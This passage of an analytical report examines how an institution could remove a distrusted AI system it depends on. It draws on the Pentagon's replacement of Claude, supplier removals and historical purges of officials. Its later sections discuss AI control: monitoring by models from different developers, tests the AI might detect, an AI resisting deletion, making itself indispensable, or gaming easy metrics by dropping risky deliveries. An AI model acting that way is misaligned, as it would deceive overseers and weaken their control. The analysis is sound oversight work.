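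Less visibly, users also lost their knowledge of when to doubt the answers. People who had worked with Claude for months had learned which prompts it handled badly and which answers to check. Kahn, who studies how people over-rely on machines, worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The most skilled users had the most to relearn. The six planners in the supply office would have the same problem if another AI replaced theirs.

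Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, gave the longest forecast. He told Reuters that certifying a replacement system for military use could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor expected recertification to take months. The Pentagon finished sooner than Saunders expected, probably in part because it had shortened accreditation for new AI suppliers that spring.

His forecast may still be right for some systems. The October announcement concerned the end of Claude's use, not whether the changeover was complete. A unit could meet the deadline by switching Claude off and managing without it. The Pentagon hasn't disclosed how many units did that or how many rebuilt systems it has certified.

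### Staff who expected the order to be reversed

Many staff thought the removal was a mistake, and some delayed it. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create new workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle before the six-month deadline. Others obeyed because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this."

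Waiting for a settlement was reasonable, because someone who rebuilt a year's work in March might have had to undo the changes in June if the two sides settled. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he thought they were "very close" to an agreement. In April Anthropic was discussing its new Mythos model with White House officials, and the press reported that the National Security Agency was beginning to use it. Two lawsuits were also under way.

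Contractors therefore had to choose between switching fully to another supplier and removing Claude in a way they could quickly reverse. A reversible removal preserves copies, credentials and habits, all of which a victor that feared its AI would want to eliminate.

Each new workflow staff built on Claude after the order also added to the work of removing it. The supply office's schedule allows a week for a freeze on new uses, but Pentagon staff ignored the spirit of such a freeze during a war because they had urgent work and a tool they liked. A victor's officers might do the same, especially if they thought their leaders would change their minds as soon as fuel ran short.

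Some of this resistance reflected a preference for Claude rather than lock-in, since many of these users would have chosen it again. One contractor called it "the best" and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some of the problems staff attributed to switching were ones they expected from using a worse tool, and these would have continued after the changeover ended.

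### Whether the replacements were worse

Michael gave a very different account in September. He said that the move had been "great", that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude, and that they found Grok much faster than either. He again criticised reliance on one model, this time because the leading model changes so often.

Both accounts may have been accurate when they were given. The complaints came early in the removal, when staff were comparing a familiar tool with unfamiliar ones. Michael spoke about half a year later, after new models had come out. Each side also had reasons to see the change as it did. Michael was responsible for it. The staff and contractors, mostly anonymous, had put their own time into Claude, and some would have to do the rebuilding.

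Another official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison is little evidence about the models themselves. A better test would give the same analysts the same intelligence tasks with Claude and with its replacements, and measure errors as well as time. If the Pentagon has run such a test, it has not published the results.

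### Why a victor could find it harder

The Pentagon has not published the total cost of the removal, the number of systems that used Claude or the number of exemptions Davies granted. Under their agreement, the Pentagon expected to pay Anthropic at most $200 million over two years, but that figure excludes what Palantir and other contractors spent on rebuilding and what the military lost while analysts worked more slowly. Without figures for those costs, it is unclear whether the removal was cheap or a rich department could simply afford a large bill.

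The length of the removal is better documented, and a little over seven months looks encouraging. But the Pentagon had several advantages that a victor might lack. Rival companies sold similarly capable models, and one was ready to sign on the day of the order. The military had built nothing physical around Claude's speed, so it had no equivalent of the hospital fuel tanks that delayed the supply office's schedule. Claude advised people who still made the decisions. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help with a move to another company, though Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not cooperate.

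The Pentagon could also keep using Claude until each replacement was ready, so the removal did not interrupt the war. It could tolerate this because its stated fear was that Anthropic might tamper with the software, and Anthropic could not reach the copies already on the Pentagon's networks. The Pentagon worried most about the next version, which it could decline to install. A victor that suspects the AI itself would not be reassured by isolating it from its maker, and would still be relying on it to plan supplies until the changeover was complete.

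## Removing distrusted suppliers of equipment, software and services

Organisations tried to remove suppliers they distrusted long before the Pentagon did the same with an AI supplier, and many found it harder. The Pentagon could turn to a rival model on the day of the order, while phone companies, a post office, an air force and a space agency were limited to whatever substitutes existed, and some had none.

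### Chinese equipment in American phone networks

Many small American phone and internet companies, often in rural areas, bought equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE because it was cheap. US officials feared that the Chinese government could use it to spy on American networks or disrupt them. Under a law signed in March 2020, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, runs a programme known as "rip and replace". It pays companies to remove and destroy the equipment and install replacements. The companies had substitutes from the start, because Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung sold equipment that did the same job.

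Congress provided $1.9 billion for the reimbursement programme, but the approved costs came to $4.98 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Congress did not cover the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024, when it let the FCC borrow the money. The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 from a radio frequency auction that had raised $3.572 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026). The government could afford the programme, but it took four years to find a way to pay for it.

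Each company has a year from its first payment to finish. For the smaller companies, the FCC restarted that year on 8 May 2025, once it could pay their approved costs in full. They had finished 13 of 126 projects by December 2025 and 53, or 42%, by mid-June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Full funding probably explains much of this increase. However, the deadline fell in May 2026, and a project counts as finished only when the company certifies it, so some companies may have finished the work earlier and certified it late.

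Most of the companies that missed the deadline received extensions. *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List* (Neenan, 2026) reported in September that the FCC had recently granted more. The FCC at first turned away Level 3, a larger company, for lack of funds. Level 3 now has until May 2027, and its allocation covers only about 30% of its approved costs.

Paying all the companies at once may itself have caused delays. In spring 2026, about 35% of the companies that sent progress reports had trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months before. They mentioned long waits, higher prices and competition for the same products. The share reporting labour shortages rose from 9% to 15%, and the share reporting trouble with the weather from 4% to 15%. Part of the increase in reported problems may be due to companies no longer sending reports once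 they finish, which leaves the harder projects in the count.

Removal has also been hard to verify, even though inspectors can physically count the equipment. One Utah provider admitted that it could not confirm it had properly destroyed its equipment and paid $11,000 to settle an FCC investigation, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. The FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty against another company for refusing to let inspectors into two of its premises.

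### The Post Office's Horizon system

The British Post Office has used Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu, for its branch accounts since about 2000. Horizon often showed money missing from branches, and between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office prosecuted about 700 of the sub-postmasters who ran them. Many of those prosecuted said the system was wrong.

In a December 2019 judgment, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), a High Court judge called the version of the Post Office's Horizon software used until 2010 "not remotely robust". He found the robustness of its successor questionable and the version introduced in 2017 far better. Parliament overturned Horizon-related convictions in 2024, but the Post Office still runs its branches on Horizon.

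The Post Office had been trying to leave Fujitsu since 2012. One obstacle was that it didn't own the core of the software, according to the BBC's *Post Office paid £600m to continue using Horizon*. Treasury officials had warned before the contract was signed in 1999 that whoever owned the code could later demand a costly settlement. The Post Office could not inspect the part that processed transactions, so it relied on Fujitsu's word that the software worked. A judge found that Fujitsu's technical information had not always been accurate.

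Three attempts to escape failed:

- In 2016 the Post Office gave up on a replacement from IBM, at a cost of £40 million. It then extended Fujitsu's contract by at least four years for £107 million.
- It tried to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to Amazon's cloud, but met what it called "fundamental technical challenges", according to The Stack, and went back to Fujitsu. The attempt wasted £31 million, according to Data Center Dynamics' *UK Post Office wasted £31m on failed cloud migration away from Horizon*.
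- It began building its own replacement, New Branch IT, for £200 million and meant to finish by March 2024. Setbacks pushed the expected cost as high as £2 billion, according to Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation*. In 2025 the Post Office abandoned the project and turned to outside suppliers.

Although the Post Office wanted to leave Fujitsu, it was by then asking the company to stay for up to five more years. Fujitsu had become reluctant to continue. Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued* reported that Fujitsu would agree to an extension only if the Post Office convinced it that a viable replacement plan existed.

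In November 2025 the Post Office extended its Horizon contract with Fujitsu by a year, to March 2027, for £41 million. The Post Office's notice, *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), said that another 6 to 12 months might be necessary. It described Horizon as five systems in one, written in outdated versions of programming languages, and said it was not possible "to simply hand this system over to another supplier". The Post Office had a reason to stress the difficulty, because procurement law let it extend the contract without competition only if it could show technical or economic obstacles to changing supplier. But a government minister also told the House of Lords that removing Fujitsu immediately would mean closing every local post office.

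The Post Office plans to replace Horizon's supplier before it replaces the software. Accenture, a consulting firm, will take over the running of Horizon from Fujitsu, including "key people", knowledge and ways of working, according to the Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme*. Accenture will also help to build a new system, and two other companies, OneView Commerce and Escher, will supply parts of it. The Accenture and OneView contracts are together worth £410 million before tax, according to Think Digital Partners' *UK digital procurement roundup May 2026* (2026). In August 2026 the Post Office was still working out the timetable and planned to introduce the new system in phases, according to its *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*.

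Ian Makgill, a procurement specialist, told the BBC that the Post Office had been unable to leave because of who owned the code. That may explain the failure with IBM, but it explains New Branch IT less well. The Post Office bought some rights to the code for £10 million in 2023, though possibly not to the core, and New Branch IT, its own new system, still failed. An internal paper from January 2017 had already listed "a lack of PO technical competence" among its problems. After almost two decades of paying Fujitsu to understand the system, the Post Office had few people who could specify a new one or tell whether a contractor was building it well.

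Horizon also improved while the Post Office was failing to replace it, which weakened the case for removing it quickly. The experts on both sides of the 2019 case agreed that the version then in use was relatively robust. In a 2024 survey for the public inquiry, seven in ten sub-postmasters still reported an unexplained discrepancy since January 2020, but the survey could not show how many the software had caused.

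### The Afghan Air Force without its contractors

The American contractors who maintained the Afghan government's aircraft left because the United States had agreed with the Taliban in February 2020 to withdraw them along with its troops. The Afghan government did not distrust the contractors and wanted them to stay. The case shows how quickly an organisation can lose a capability when its supplier leaves before anyone else can do the work.

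An earlier move away from Russian helicopters had made the Afghan air force more dependent on contractors. Afghan mechanics largely knew how to repair its Russian-designed Mi-17s. The United States had been replacing these helicopters with American Black Hawks, partly to stop buying from Russia. Contractors did nearly all the maintenance on the Black Hawks.

In January 2021 SIGAR, the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, recommended that military commanders finish a plan for maintaining the aircraft in case the contractors had to leave. The United States withdrew on-site contract maintenance that May.

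Within weeks, five of the Afghan air force's seven types of aircraft became much less available. The share of AC-208 light attack planes ready for missions fell from about 93% in April and May to 63% in June, and the share of Black Hawks fell from 77% to 39%, according to SIGAR data in *After US Withdrawal, Can Afghan Air Force Keep Planes Flying?* (2021). The United States set up a supply depot in another country to send in spare parts. Aircraft that needed major repairs went abroad, where 25 helicopters were waiting or under repair at the end of June.

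The Taliban's rapid advance was also a cause, because the aircraft flew more and took more damage. The loss of maintenance made that damage more serious. According to *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force*, aircraft with battle damage or due for maintenance stayed on the ground once the contractors had gone.

The army suffered too, because it depended on the air force to carry stockpiles that it could not move fast enough by road. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) describes units complaining that they lacked ammunition, food and water. The contractors had also been training Afghan mechanics at regional airfields, which might eventually have made the contractors unnecessary, but the training stopped when they left. SIGAR reports that nobody had expected the air force to be self-sufficient before 2030, but it had only about three months before Kabul fell on 15 August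 2021.

A former US commander told SIGAR that the Americans had built the Afghan army to rely on contractor support and that it "can't function" without it, according to VOA. In a 2022 interim report, SIGAR called the decision to withdraw American forces and contractors the most important single factor in the collapse. That decision also took away American airstrikes and badly damaged morale, and SIGAR also blamed the Afghan president's constant replacement of commanders. The US Defense Department disputed some of SIGAR's conclusions. A well-maintained air force might not have saved the government, but the readiness figures show how little time the Afghans had to find new mechanics.

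### The SpaceX contracts

In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk, President Trump threatened to cancel the federal contracts of Musk's companies. Musk replied that his rocket company, SpaceX, would retire its Dragon spacecraft, then withdrew the threat within hours. Dragon was the only American spacecraft able to carry astronauts to and from the International Space Station, as Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter asking about the government's contingency plans.

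A few days later, an official at the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, asked the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies to fill in a "scorecard" on SpaceX. The agencies had to list what each contract was worth and whether a competitor could do the job, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), a summary of a Wall Street Journal story. Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) reported that the officials concluded most of the contracts were essential to the Defense Department and NASA. By late July the government had not cancelled any, though a few faced further scrutiny.

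SpaceX's competitors were not ready to take over. Boeing's Starliner capsule had returned from its first crewed flight in 2024 without its crew, because NASA did not trust its thrusters. The Space Force had not approved United Launch Alliance's Vulcan rocket for military missions until March 2025. SpaceX was due to fly more than two dozen national security missions over the next few years, and cancelling them would probably have derailed military and intelligence operations in space, according to Breaking Defense's *Amid Trump, Musk blowup, canceling SpaceX contracts could cripple DoD launch program* (2025).

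The government may never have seriously intended to cancel SpaceX's contracts. Reuters' sources said the White House wanted material for possible retaliation, but Reuters could not establish whether the White House meant to end any of the roughly $22 billion in contracts, according to GDN Online. A White House official said the review also covered other large contractors, according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration's Attempt To Cut Elon Musk's SpaceX Contracts Thwarted*. The conclusions come from anonymous sources, and the government has not published the scorecards.

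Even so, the method was sensible and took few resources. The officials asked what they would lose before anyone gave an order, whereas the Pentagon asked contractors where they were using Claude only after receiving an order to remove it. A victor could draw up a similar scorecard for each function its AI performs.

### Which conditions helped

These cases are too few and too different in size and motive to prove which conditions make a removal succeed, but some contrasts between them are informative.

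Having a ready substitute seems to matter most when an institution decides whether to remove a distrusted supplier. The same US administration fell out with SpaceX in 2025 and with Anthropic in 2026. It kept SpaceX, which had no equal, and dropped Anthropic, whose rivals sold similar models. Contract value may explain part of the difference, since the SpaceX contracts were worth about a hundred times as much as Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon.

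Money helps mainly once a substitute exists. American phone companies knew what to buy but waited years for the money. The Post Office spent more than £600 million on extensions after 2012, and more on failed replacements, without getting a system it could use. A large budget would help the victor build hospital fuel tanks faster, but it could not buy a trustworthy AI that nobody has made.

The cases where organisations lost experienced staff show most clearly why keeping them matters. The Afghans lost their mechanics and their teachers at the same time, and Canada's Phoenix payroll system went live after the government had cut the pay advisers who could have corrected its errors. The phone companies, by contrast, kept their own network engineers throughout. Accenture's plan to take over key people along with Horizon suggests that the Post Office has learned this, although the handover has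 not yet been shown to work.

Peace also makes removal easier, but removal can still be possible during a war if the enemy cannot exploit the weakness before the changeover ends. The Pentagon replaced Claude during a war with Iran, which was in no position to overrun the United States while analysts got used to new software. The Taliban, by contrast, were capturing Afghan districts as the helicopters stopped flying.

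The phone companies and the Post Office, like the Pentagon, could keep using the old system until the new one worked. Calls kept passing through Huawei equipment for years after Congress decided to remove it, and the Post Office still records sales on Horizon. A victor that fears its AI could turn on it at any moment may feel forced to give up the AI at once, as the Afghans had to give up their contractors.

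### How an AI that does the planning differs from equipment

An AI is easier to replace than a radio mast in some respects. The work doesn't require climbing towers in winter or getting permits to dig on federal land, and an organization can deploy a new model to every office on the same day. This helps to explain why phone companies have needed years to replace their equipment, while the Pentagon needed months to replace its AI.

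Phone equipment follows published standards, and a handset connects to a Nokia mast in the same way as to a Huawei one. An engineer can therefore specify what the replacement must do and test it against that specification. The supply office has no such specification for its AI's judgement about which depot can wait.

The Afghan contractors were a closer match for a planning AI than Huawei's equipment was. Most of the Black Hawks remained after the contractors left, but the ability to diagnose and repair them was gone, and the share ready to fly fell by half in about a month. Similarly, if the victor removed its AI, it would keep its lorries, warehouses and fuel but might not know where to send supplies.

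Planning a removal also takes analysis, and an organisation may depend on the AI system for that analysis. The phone companies' engineers could work out how to replace Huawei's equipment themselves, and the officials who filled in the scorecards did not work for SpaceX. In the supply office, however, the AI has the best figures on stocks, routes and demand, so it would also produce the best estimate of what its own removal would cost. The six remaining planners would struggle to check that estimate.

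The Post Office had a milder form of this problem. Horizon kept a complete record of what each sub-postmaster typed, but the Post Office had to request it from Fujitsu and did not consult the full record before deciding how to correct an account. Fujitsu staff could also alter branch data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and until 2015 the system kept no proper log of what they did, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*. In July 2016 the Post Office's chief executive asked for a point-by-point answer to one critic's account of Horizon's errors, but later that day a colleague told staff to stop work on it. The reason is redacted, and the judge could not think of a justifiable one.

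Sub-postmasters eventually proved that Horizon was at fault because they knew for themselves what had happened at the counter, and because the Post Office, after first denying that Fujitsu's error logs existed, produced them during the court case. An institution that lets an AI do both the counting and the planning may have nobody left who knows enough independently to challenge its results.

The table compares the four cases with the removal of Claude.

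| What the owner relied on | Reason for removal | Substitute | Planned time | Actual time | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and ZTE equipment | Fear of Chinese spying or disruption | On sale throughout | 1 year from each company's first payment | Over 6 years since the law, unfinished | $4.98 billion approved | 42% of projects complete in June 2026 |
| Horizon | Errors in accounts, and code the Post Office could not inspect | None without heavy adaptation | Own replacement due by March 2024 | 14 years since the search began, unfinished | Over £600 million in extensions, plus failed replacements | Still in use |
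| Afghan Air Force's contractors | US agreement with the Taliban, not Afghan distrust | Too few trained mechanics | Self-sufficiency in 2030 at the earliest | Contractors gone within weeks | No separate figure | Black Hawk readiness halved in about a month, and the government fell that summer |
| SpaceX | Quarrel between Trump and Musk | Rivals not ready | No removal date set | Review reported after 6 weeks | About $22 billion in contracts at stake | No contract cancelled by late July 2025 |
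| Claude | Dispute over limits on military use, and fear of interference by Anthropic | Rival models | 6 months | Just over 7 months | Not published | Use reported to have ended in October 2026 |

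## New rulers and the officials they could not do without

A government that takes power by war or revolution usually inherits officials who served the other side. It needs them because they know how to run the courts, the railways and the army, but it suspects that some of them want it to fail. The victor has much the same problem with its AI. Historians know how several governments fared with their officials, but there is no comparable record for AI.

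### Weber's argument

In *Economy and Society*, which his widow published in 1921–22, the German sociologist Max Weber explained why rulers depend on officials. He described bureaucracy as an "ideal type", a simplified model to compare with real cases. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) summarises the model as a disciplined hierarchy of professional public servants who follow rules and owe their posts to merit.

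Weber thought that a bureaucracy, once established, was among the hardest social structures to destroy. He gave three reasons:

- Officials have specialised knowledge from long training, so a ruler who deals with them is like an amateur facing an expert.
- They divide the work into narrow tasks that fit together, and each official becomes very good at one of them.
- The population depends on the work continuing. If it stops, the result is chaos, and people recruited in a hurry from the public can't easily put it right.

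He also argued that the apparatus will work for anyone who gains control of it. Officials owe loyalty to an office rather than a person, they need the salary, and none of them can stop the apparatus alone. An occupying enemy therefore "merely needs to change the top officials". When Bismarck resigned after decades in power, he was surprised to see the ministers he had made dependent on him carry on as if nothing much had happened.

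Weber argued that officials do not rule merely because they are indispensable. If being indispensable gave people power, he pointed out, slaves would have held it wherever they did the necessary work. But officials can hide what they know and ignore orders they dislike. Frederick the Great's decrees against serfdom failed because his officials treated them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Rulers respond by using experts to check one another and by keeping ambitious candidates ready to replace anyone uncooperative, both of which require more than one expert.

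### The Tsar's officers in the Red Army

The Bolsheviks took power in Russia in 1917 with little military experience and no plan for a regular army. Within months they faced a German advance and a civil war against the Whites, whose forces included many former imperial officers. Leon Trotsky, who ran the war effort, decided to recruit such officers too. In an April 1918 speech on employing former generals, he told critics that "there is danger in everything," but that the army needed teachers who understood war.

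Only about 8,000 former tsarist officers volunteered in early 1918, so that summer the government conscripted all those in its territory, according to Whitewood's *The Red Army and the Terror*. Incomplete figures put their share of the Red Army's officers at 76% in 1918, 53% in 1919 and 42.5% in 1920.

The most valuable officers were graduates of the imperial General Staff academy, who knew how to plan the movement and supply of whole armies. In *Роль специалистов Генерального штаба в победе Красной армии*, Ganin (2013) counted how many of the senior posts they held between 1918 and 1922.

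| Post | People who held it | Academy graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Commander-in-chief | 2 | 2 (100%) |
| Chief of staff of a front | 30 | 28 (93%) |
| Commander of a front | 21 | 11 (52%) |
| Chief of staff of an army | 148 | 105 (71%) |
| Commander of an army | 106 | 43 (41%) |

Party members kept most of the political posts above the officers' own, so the officers had a technical role and the party made the main decisions. A political commissar, usually a party member, watched each officer and countersigned his orders. In September 1918 Trotsky ordered the arrest of defectors' families, telling officers that a traitor also betrayed his "fathers, mothers, sisters, brothers, wives and children" (*Holding Families of Officers Hostage*). That December he restricted important posts to men whose families lived in Soviet territory.

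Some officers still changed sides, and the most damaging betrayals came early. In July 1918 Mikhail Muravyov, who commanded the eastern front, led a mutiny that helped anti-Bolshevik forces take the city of Simbirsk. Almost the whole General Staff academy went over to the enemy that summer. The threat to families did not stop every defection. In 1919 a former colonel named Vsevolodov defected while commanding the 9th Army, according to the hobby site Pygmy Wars.

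The officers' overall reliability is hard to judge. Whitewood cites Orlando Figes, a historian, who found that 60 former imperial officers deserted to the enemy between August and November 1919, compared with 373 other officers. If former imperial officers made up about half the total, they deserted at about a sixth of the others' rate. Yet Ganin estimates that almost one in three academy graduates fled the Red Army between 1918 and 1920. Both could be right, since Figes counted all kinds of officer over a few months and Ganin followed a small elite for three years. Averages can therefore mislead a victor, because the people able to do the most harm may be much less reliable than the rest.

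Few of the academy's graduates had chosen their side out of conviction. According to a review by Tarasov, Ganin found that 39.3% served the Reds, 46.6% the Whites and the rest various national armies. The graduates mostly wanted to support their families, continue their careers or stay safe, and they often joined whoever controlled the place where they lived. This fits Weber's view that trained officials will work for almost anyone.

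Trained staff were so scarce that the Bolsheviks took risks to keep them. In August 1920 the Red Army had one General Staff specialist for every 1,215 soldiers, while the White army in Crimea soon afterwards had one for every 65. The government let some officers out of prison to work while it investigated them. Of two former generals it had arrested in the same case, Zagiu stayed at his post and Iazykov fled to the Whites.

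Ganin concludes that supervision by commissars broadly worked. He is less sure about the threats, which made officers work harder but also made them afraid to use their initiative and drove some to defect. Jukums Vatsetis, the first commander-in-chief in Ganin's table, complained that people saw the specialists as a necessary evil, to be thrown away later like a squeezed lemon. In July 1919 he was accused of joining a conspiracy, but the case soon collapsed.

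Replacing the old officers took much longer than winning the war. A new staff academy opened in late 1918, but its first class was not due to graduate until 1921. The old officers taught many of the new ones and wrote their regulations. By about the end of the 1920s, Soviet schools had trained roughly nine-tenths of the army's commanders. In one military district, however, graduates of the old staff academy served as chief of staff until 1938, with one short break.

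The Bolsheviks had survived several real betrayals during the civil war, but by 1937 the suspicion had spread well beyond the Tsar's officers. In 1937 and 1938 Stalin's purge struck more than 35,000 army leaders, many of whom had made their careers under the Bolsheviks, and did the army enormous damage. Whitewood argues that Stalin wrongly believed foreign agents had infiltrated the army.

### Officials in Germany after 1945

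*The Present Status of Denazification* (1950) records that the Allies occupying Germany agreed to remove Nazis who had been "more than nominal participants" from public posts. In the American zone, the strictest of the four, the authorities dismissed or suspended tens of thousands of officials, judges, teachers and police officers, according to The Insider. German tribunals then took over the cases, partly to bring lesser offenders back into society. They tried about 950,000 people in the American zone and classed fewer than 2,000 as major offenders and about half as followers.

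In 1951 the West German parliament restored the rights of most former officials. The Insider attributes the law to a shortage of qualified staff, public pressure and rising tension with the Soviet Union. Most of the officials whom the Americans and British had barred for life returned to office. According to JTA's *German Court Rules on Reinstatement of Dismissed Nazi Officials*, the country's highest court later ruled that they had only been suspended and were entitled to seniority and pensions for the years in between.

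Former Nazi party members made up an average of 54% of officials at the West German interior ministry after the war, and two-thirds at the peak, according to a study covered by The Local. Frank Bösch, the historian who led the study, said that the ministry hired only people with legal training, so it often had little choice.

East Germany shows that this was partly a choice. The same research project put the share at the East German interior ministry at about 14%. The Soviet authorities had dismissed most judges and trained "people's judges" to replace them, at first in courses of about six months. The new rulers got rid of the old experts quickly but accepted much worse courts, because the new judges knew less law and depended heavily on the ruling party, which used the courts against its opponents.

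West Germany's returning officials did not try to restore the Nazi state, which had lost the war and had no army. But some were in a position to protect people like themselves. In 1968 parliament passed a law on minor offences that included a technical change to the criminal code. Members failed to notice that, under the change, the time limit for charging many people who had helped to organise Nazi murders had already run out. Eduard Dreher, a former prosecutor at a Nazi special court, was the justice ministry official in charge of criminal law reform. Historians still disagree about whether he intended this effect. The victor could have the same difficulty with an AI that drafts rules, because nobody else might understand a harmful clause well enough to object, and the clause might be a mistake.

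An earlier German government had suffered more from keeping its officials. The republic founded in 1918 kept most of the Kaiser's judges, many of whom despised it. The statistician Emil Julius Gumbel counted 354 political murders by the right between 1919 and 1922, of which 326 went unpunished, and 22 by the left, of which four went unpunished. But when right-wing troops seized Berlin in March 1920, many senior civil servants refused to work for them. Their refusal and a general strike ended the coup within days. Weber was too confident that a bureaucracy will serve whoever takes control of it.

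### The Baath Party and the Iraqi army

In May 2003 the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), the American-led administration that governed Iraq after the invasion, issued two orders. The first dismissed everyone in the top four ranks of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public employment. According to the Middle East Institute, it also dismissed full party members of any rank from the top three levels of management in ministries, state companies, schools and hospitals. The second dissolved the army, the defence ministry and several other security bodies.

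According to an account on the history site Bunk, both orders overturned the White House's prewar plans, and the officials who introduced them did not think they were especially important. Paul Bremer, who ran the CPA, expected the first to affect about 20,000 people, but later estimates go as high as 100,000. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, wrote that those affected included about 40,000 schoolteachers who had joined the party only to keep their jobs. The second order put roughly 385,000 members of the armed forces out of work.

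SIGIR's *Hard Lessons* (2009), a history by the US watchdog for spending on Iraq, found that the purge left ministries with fewer capable administrators and made them less able to help with reconstruction. The first dismissals were mostly clear-cut cases of senior party members, according to Ali Allawi, later an Iraqi minister. But Raymond Odierno, the American general in charge of Kirkuk, gave teachers and doctors an amnesty on his own authority, and in April 2004 Bremer himself eased the rules so that thousands of teachers could return.

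The effect on security was worse. Former soldiers protested in Baghdad, where American troops shot two of them dead in June 2003, and the CPA agreed a few days later to pay most of the others a monthly allowance. Some former officers joined the insurgency, and a decade later several helped run Islamic State. The CPA had to build a new army while fighting was under way, and in April 2004 one of that army's first battalions refused to go to Fallujah to support American marines.

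Bremer and his advisers replied that the army had already dissolved itself. Its conscripts had gone home, looters had stripped its barracks, and recalling it would have enraged the Shia and Kurds it had persecuted. But more than 100,000 former soldiers had registered with an American colonel who was arranging emergency payments, so the Americans could have found many of them. The insurgency also had other causes, including foreign fighters and the Americans' failure to stop the looting.

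A victor can remove people abruptly when it has someone else to do their job. The Allies dissolved the German army without causing an insurgency on the scale of Iraq's. Germany was exhausted, and the Americans alone had about 1.6 million troops there when the war ended. In Iraq they had roughly 150,000, too few to take over the work of the forces they had disbanded.

The first lesson the International Center for Transitional Justice (2013) drew from Iraq was that governments should design a vetting programme rather than a purge. Party rank was easy to look up, but it was a poor guide to whether someone was dangerous and gave no indication of whether a hospital could manage without them.

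### How an AI differs from officials

These governments commonly kept experts they distrusted, or dismissed them and later let them back. Supervising the experts could make this tolerable while successors trained, though the training took about a decade in the Red Army. Abrupt removal did the most harm in Iraq, where nobody was ready to replace the people dismissed. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and none involves a government that fell because its experts betrayed it.

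The comparison is also limited because the AI differs from a body of officials in some ways. In Weber's account, an individual official cannot bring the bureaucracy to a halt, but the victor's AI plans the fuel, runs the payroll and balances the grid, and may be able to stop all three. The Tsar's officers were divided among several armies and wanted different things, so no single change of mind could have brought down the Red Army. A thousand copies of one AI model may all have the same aims, and may all act on them in the same circumstances.

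Trotsky's safeguards would be hard to reproduce with an AI. It has no family to arrest and no pension to lose. Threatening to delete it might have no effect, or might give it a reason to resist. A commissar could read an order to attack a village before signing it, but the supply office's AI issues a new plan every ten minutes. Anyone who checked every plan properly would slow the army down, and could keep up only by signing plans without reading them.

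The Bolsheviks' dependence on old officers lessened with time, because the old officers retired and young ones could learn everything they knew. Time would not lessen dependence on an AI in the same way, because an AI doesn't age and even planners who regained their lost skills could not match its speed.

In other respects the victor is better off than Trotsky, who had no way to simulate a front and see whether Muravyov would mutiny if he commanded it. The victor can copy its AI and run it through thousands of simulated crises, including some in which it could steal fuel without anyone noticing. The results would be much less reliable if the AI could tell that it was being tested, but no government could test its human officials this way.

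The victor can also confine a copy of the AI to one province, with no access to the others and no memory of past work, whereas an officer who changed posts took what he knew with him. The victor may be able to buy a successor instead of training one, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude.

Weber's advice to set experts against one another would work best with models from different developers, because a second copy of the same AI might share the first one's aims and overlook whatever it was hiding. Similarly, a replacement trained on the old AI's plans might learn its faults along with its methods. The Red Army's new officers faced a comparable situation, since they learned their trade from the men they would replace.

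## How dependence can defeat human control of an AI system

Because the faction in the scenario was losing a war, it came to depend on its AI, which only had to do its job well. Writers on AI safety have described how ordinary competition could make whole societies similarly dependent without anyone intending it. Some also fear that a misaligned AI would deliberately deepen this dependence, because people rarely switch off a system they can't do without.

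These dangers call for different precautions. Keeping some planners in practice slows the dependence that competition produces. If the AI is trying to make itself indispensable, the victor also has to doubt the AI's records and advice.

### Dependence that nobody intends

In an early account, *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) expected a slow failure and thought it unlikely that a powerful AI would surprise its makers and quickly seize control. He expected AI systems to become very good at reaching goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, and much less good at achieving what people want, such as less crime. People would correct the worst results for a while, but eventually the systems would become too complicated for unaided human reasoning, and people would need more AI to correct them. A country that slowed down would fall behind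 economically and militarily.

In the supply office, the easy measure might be the share of convoys that arrive on time. The AI could raise that share by cancelling the riskiest deliveries, and the figures would then leave out the depots in most danger.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. A government needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so it has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. This need may matter more than voting, which is the more visible form of control. The 1920 coup in Berlin failed partly because senior civil servants refused to work for it. A coup leader whose ministries ran on AI could have managed without them.

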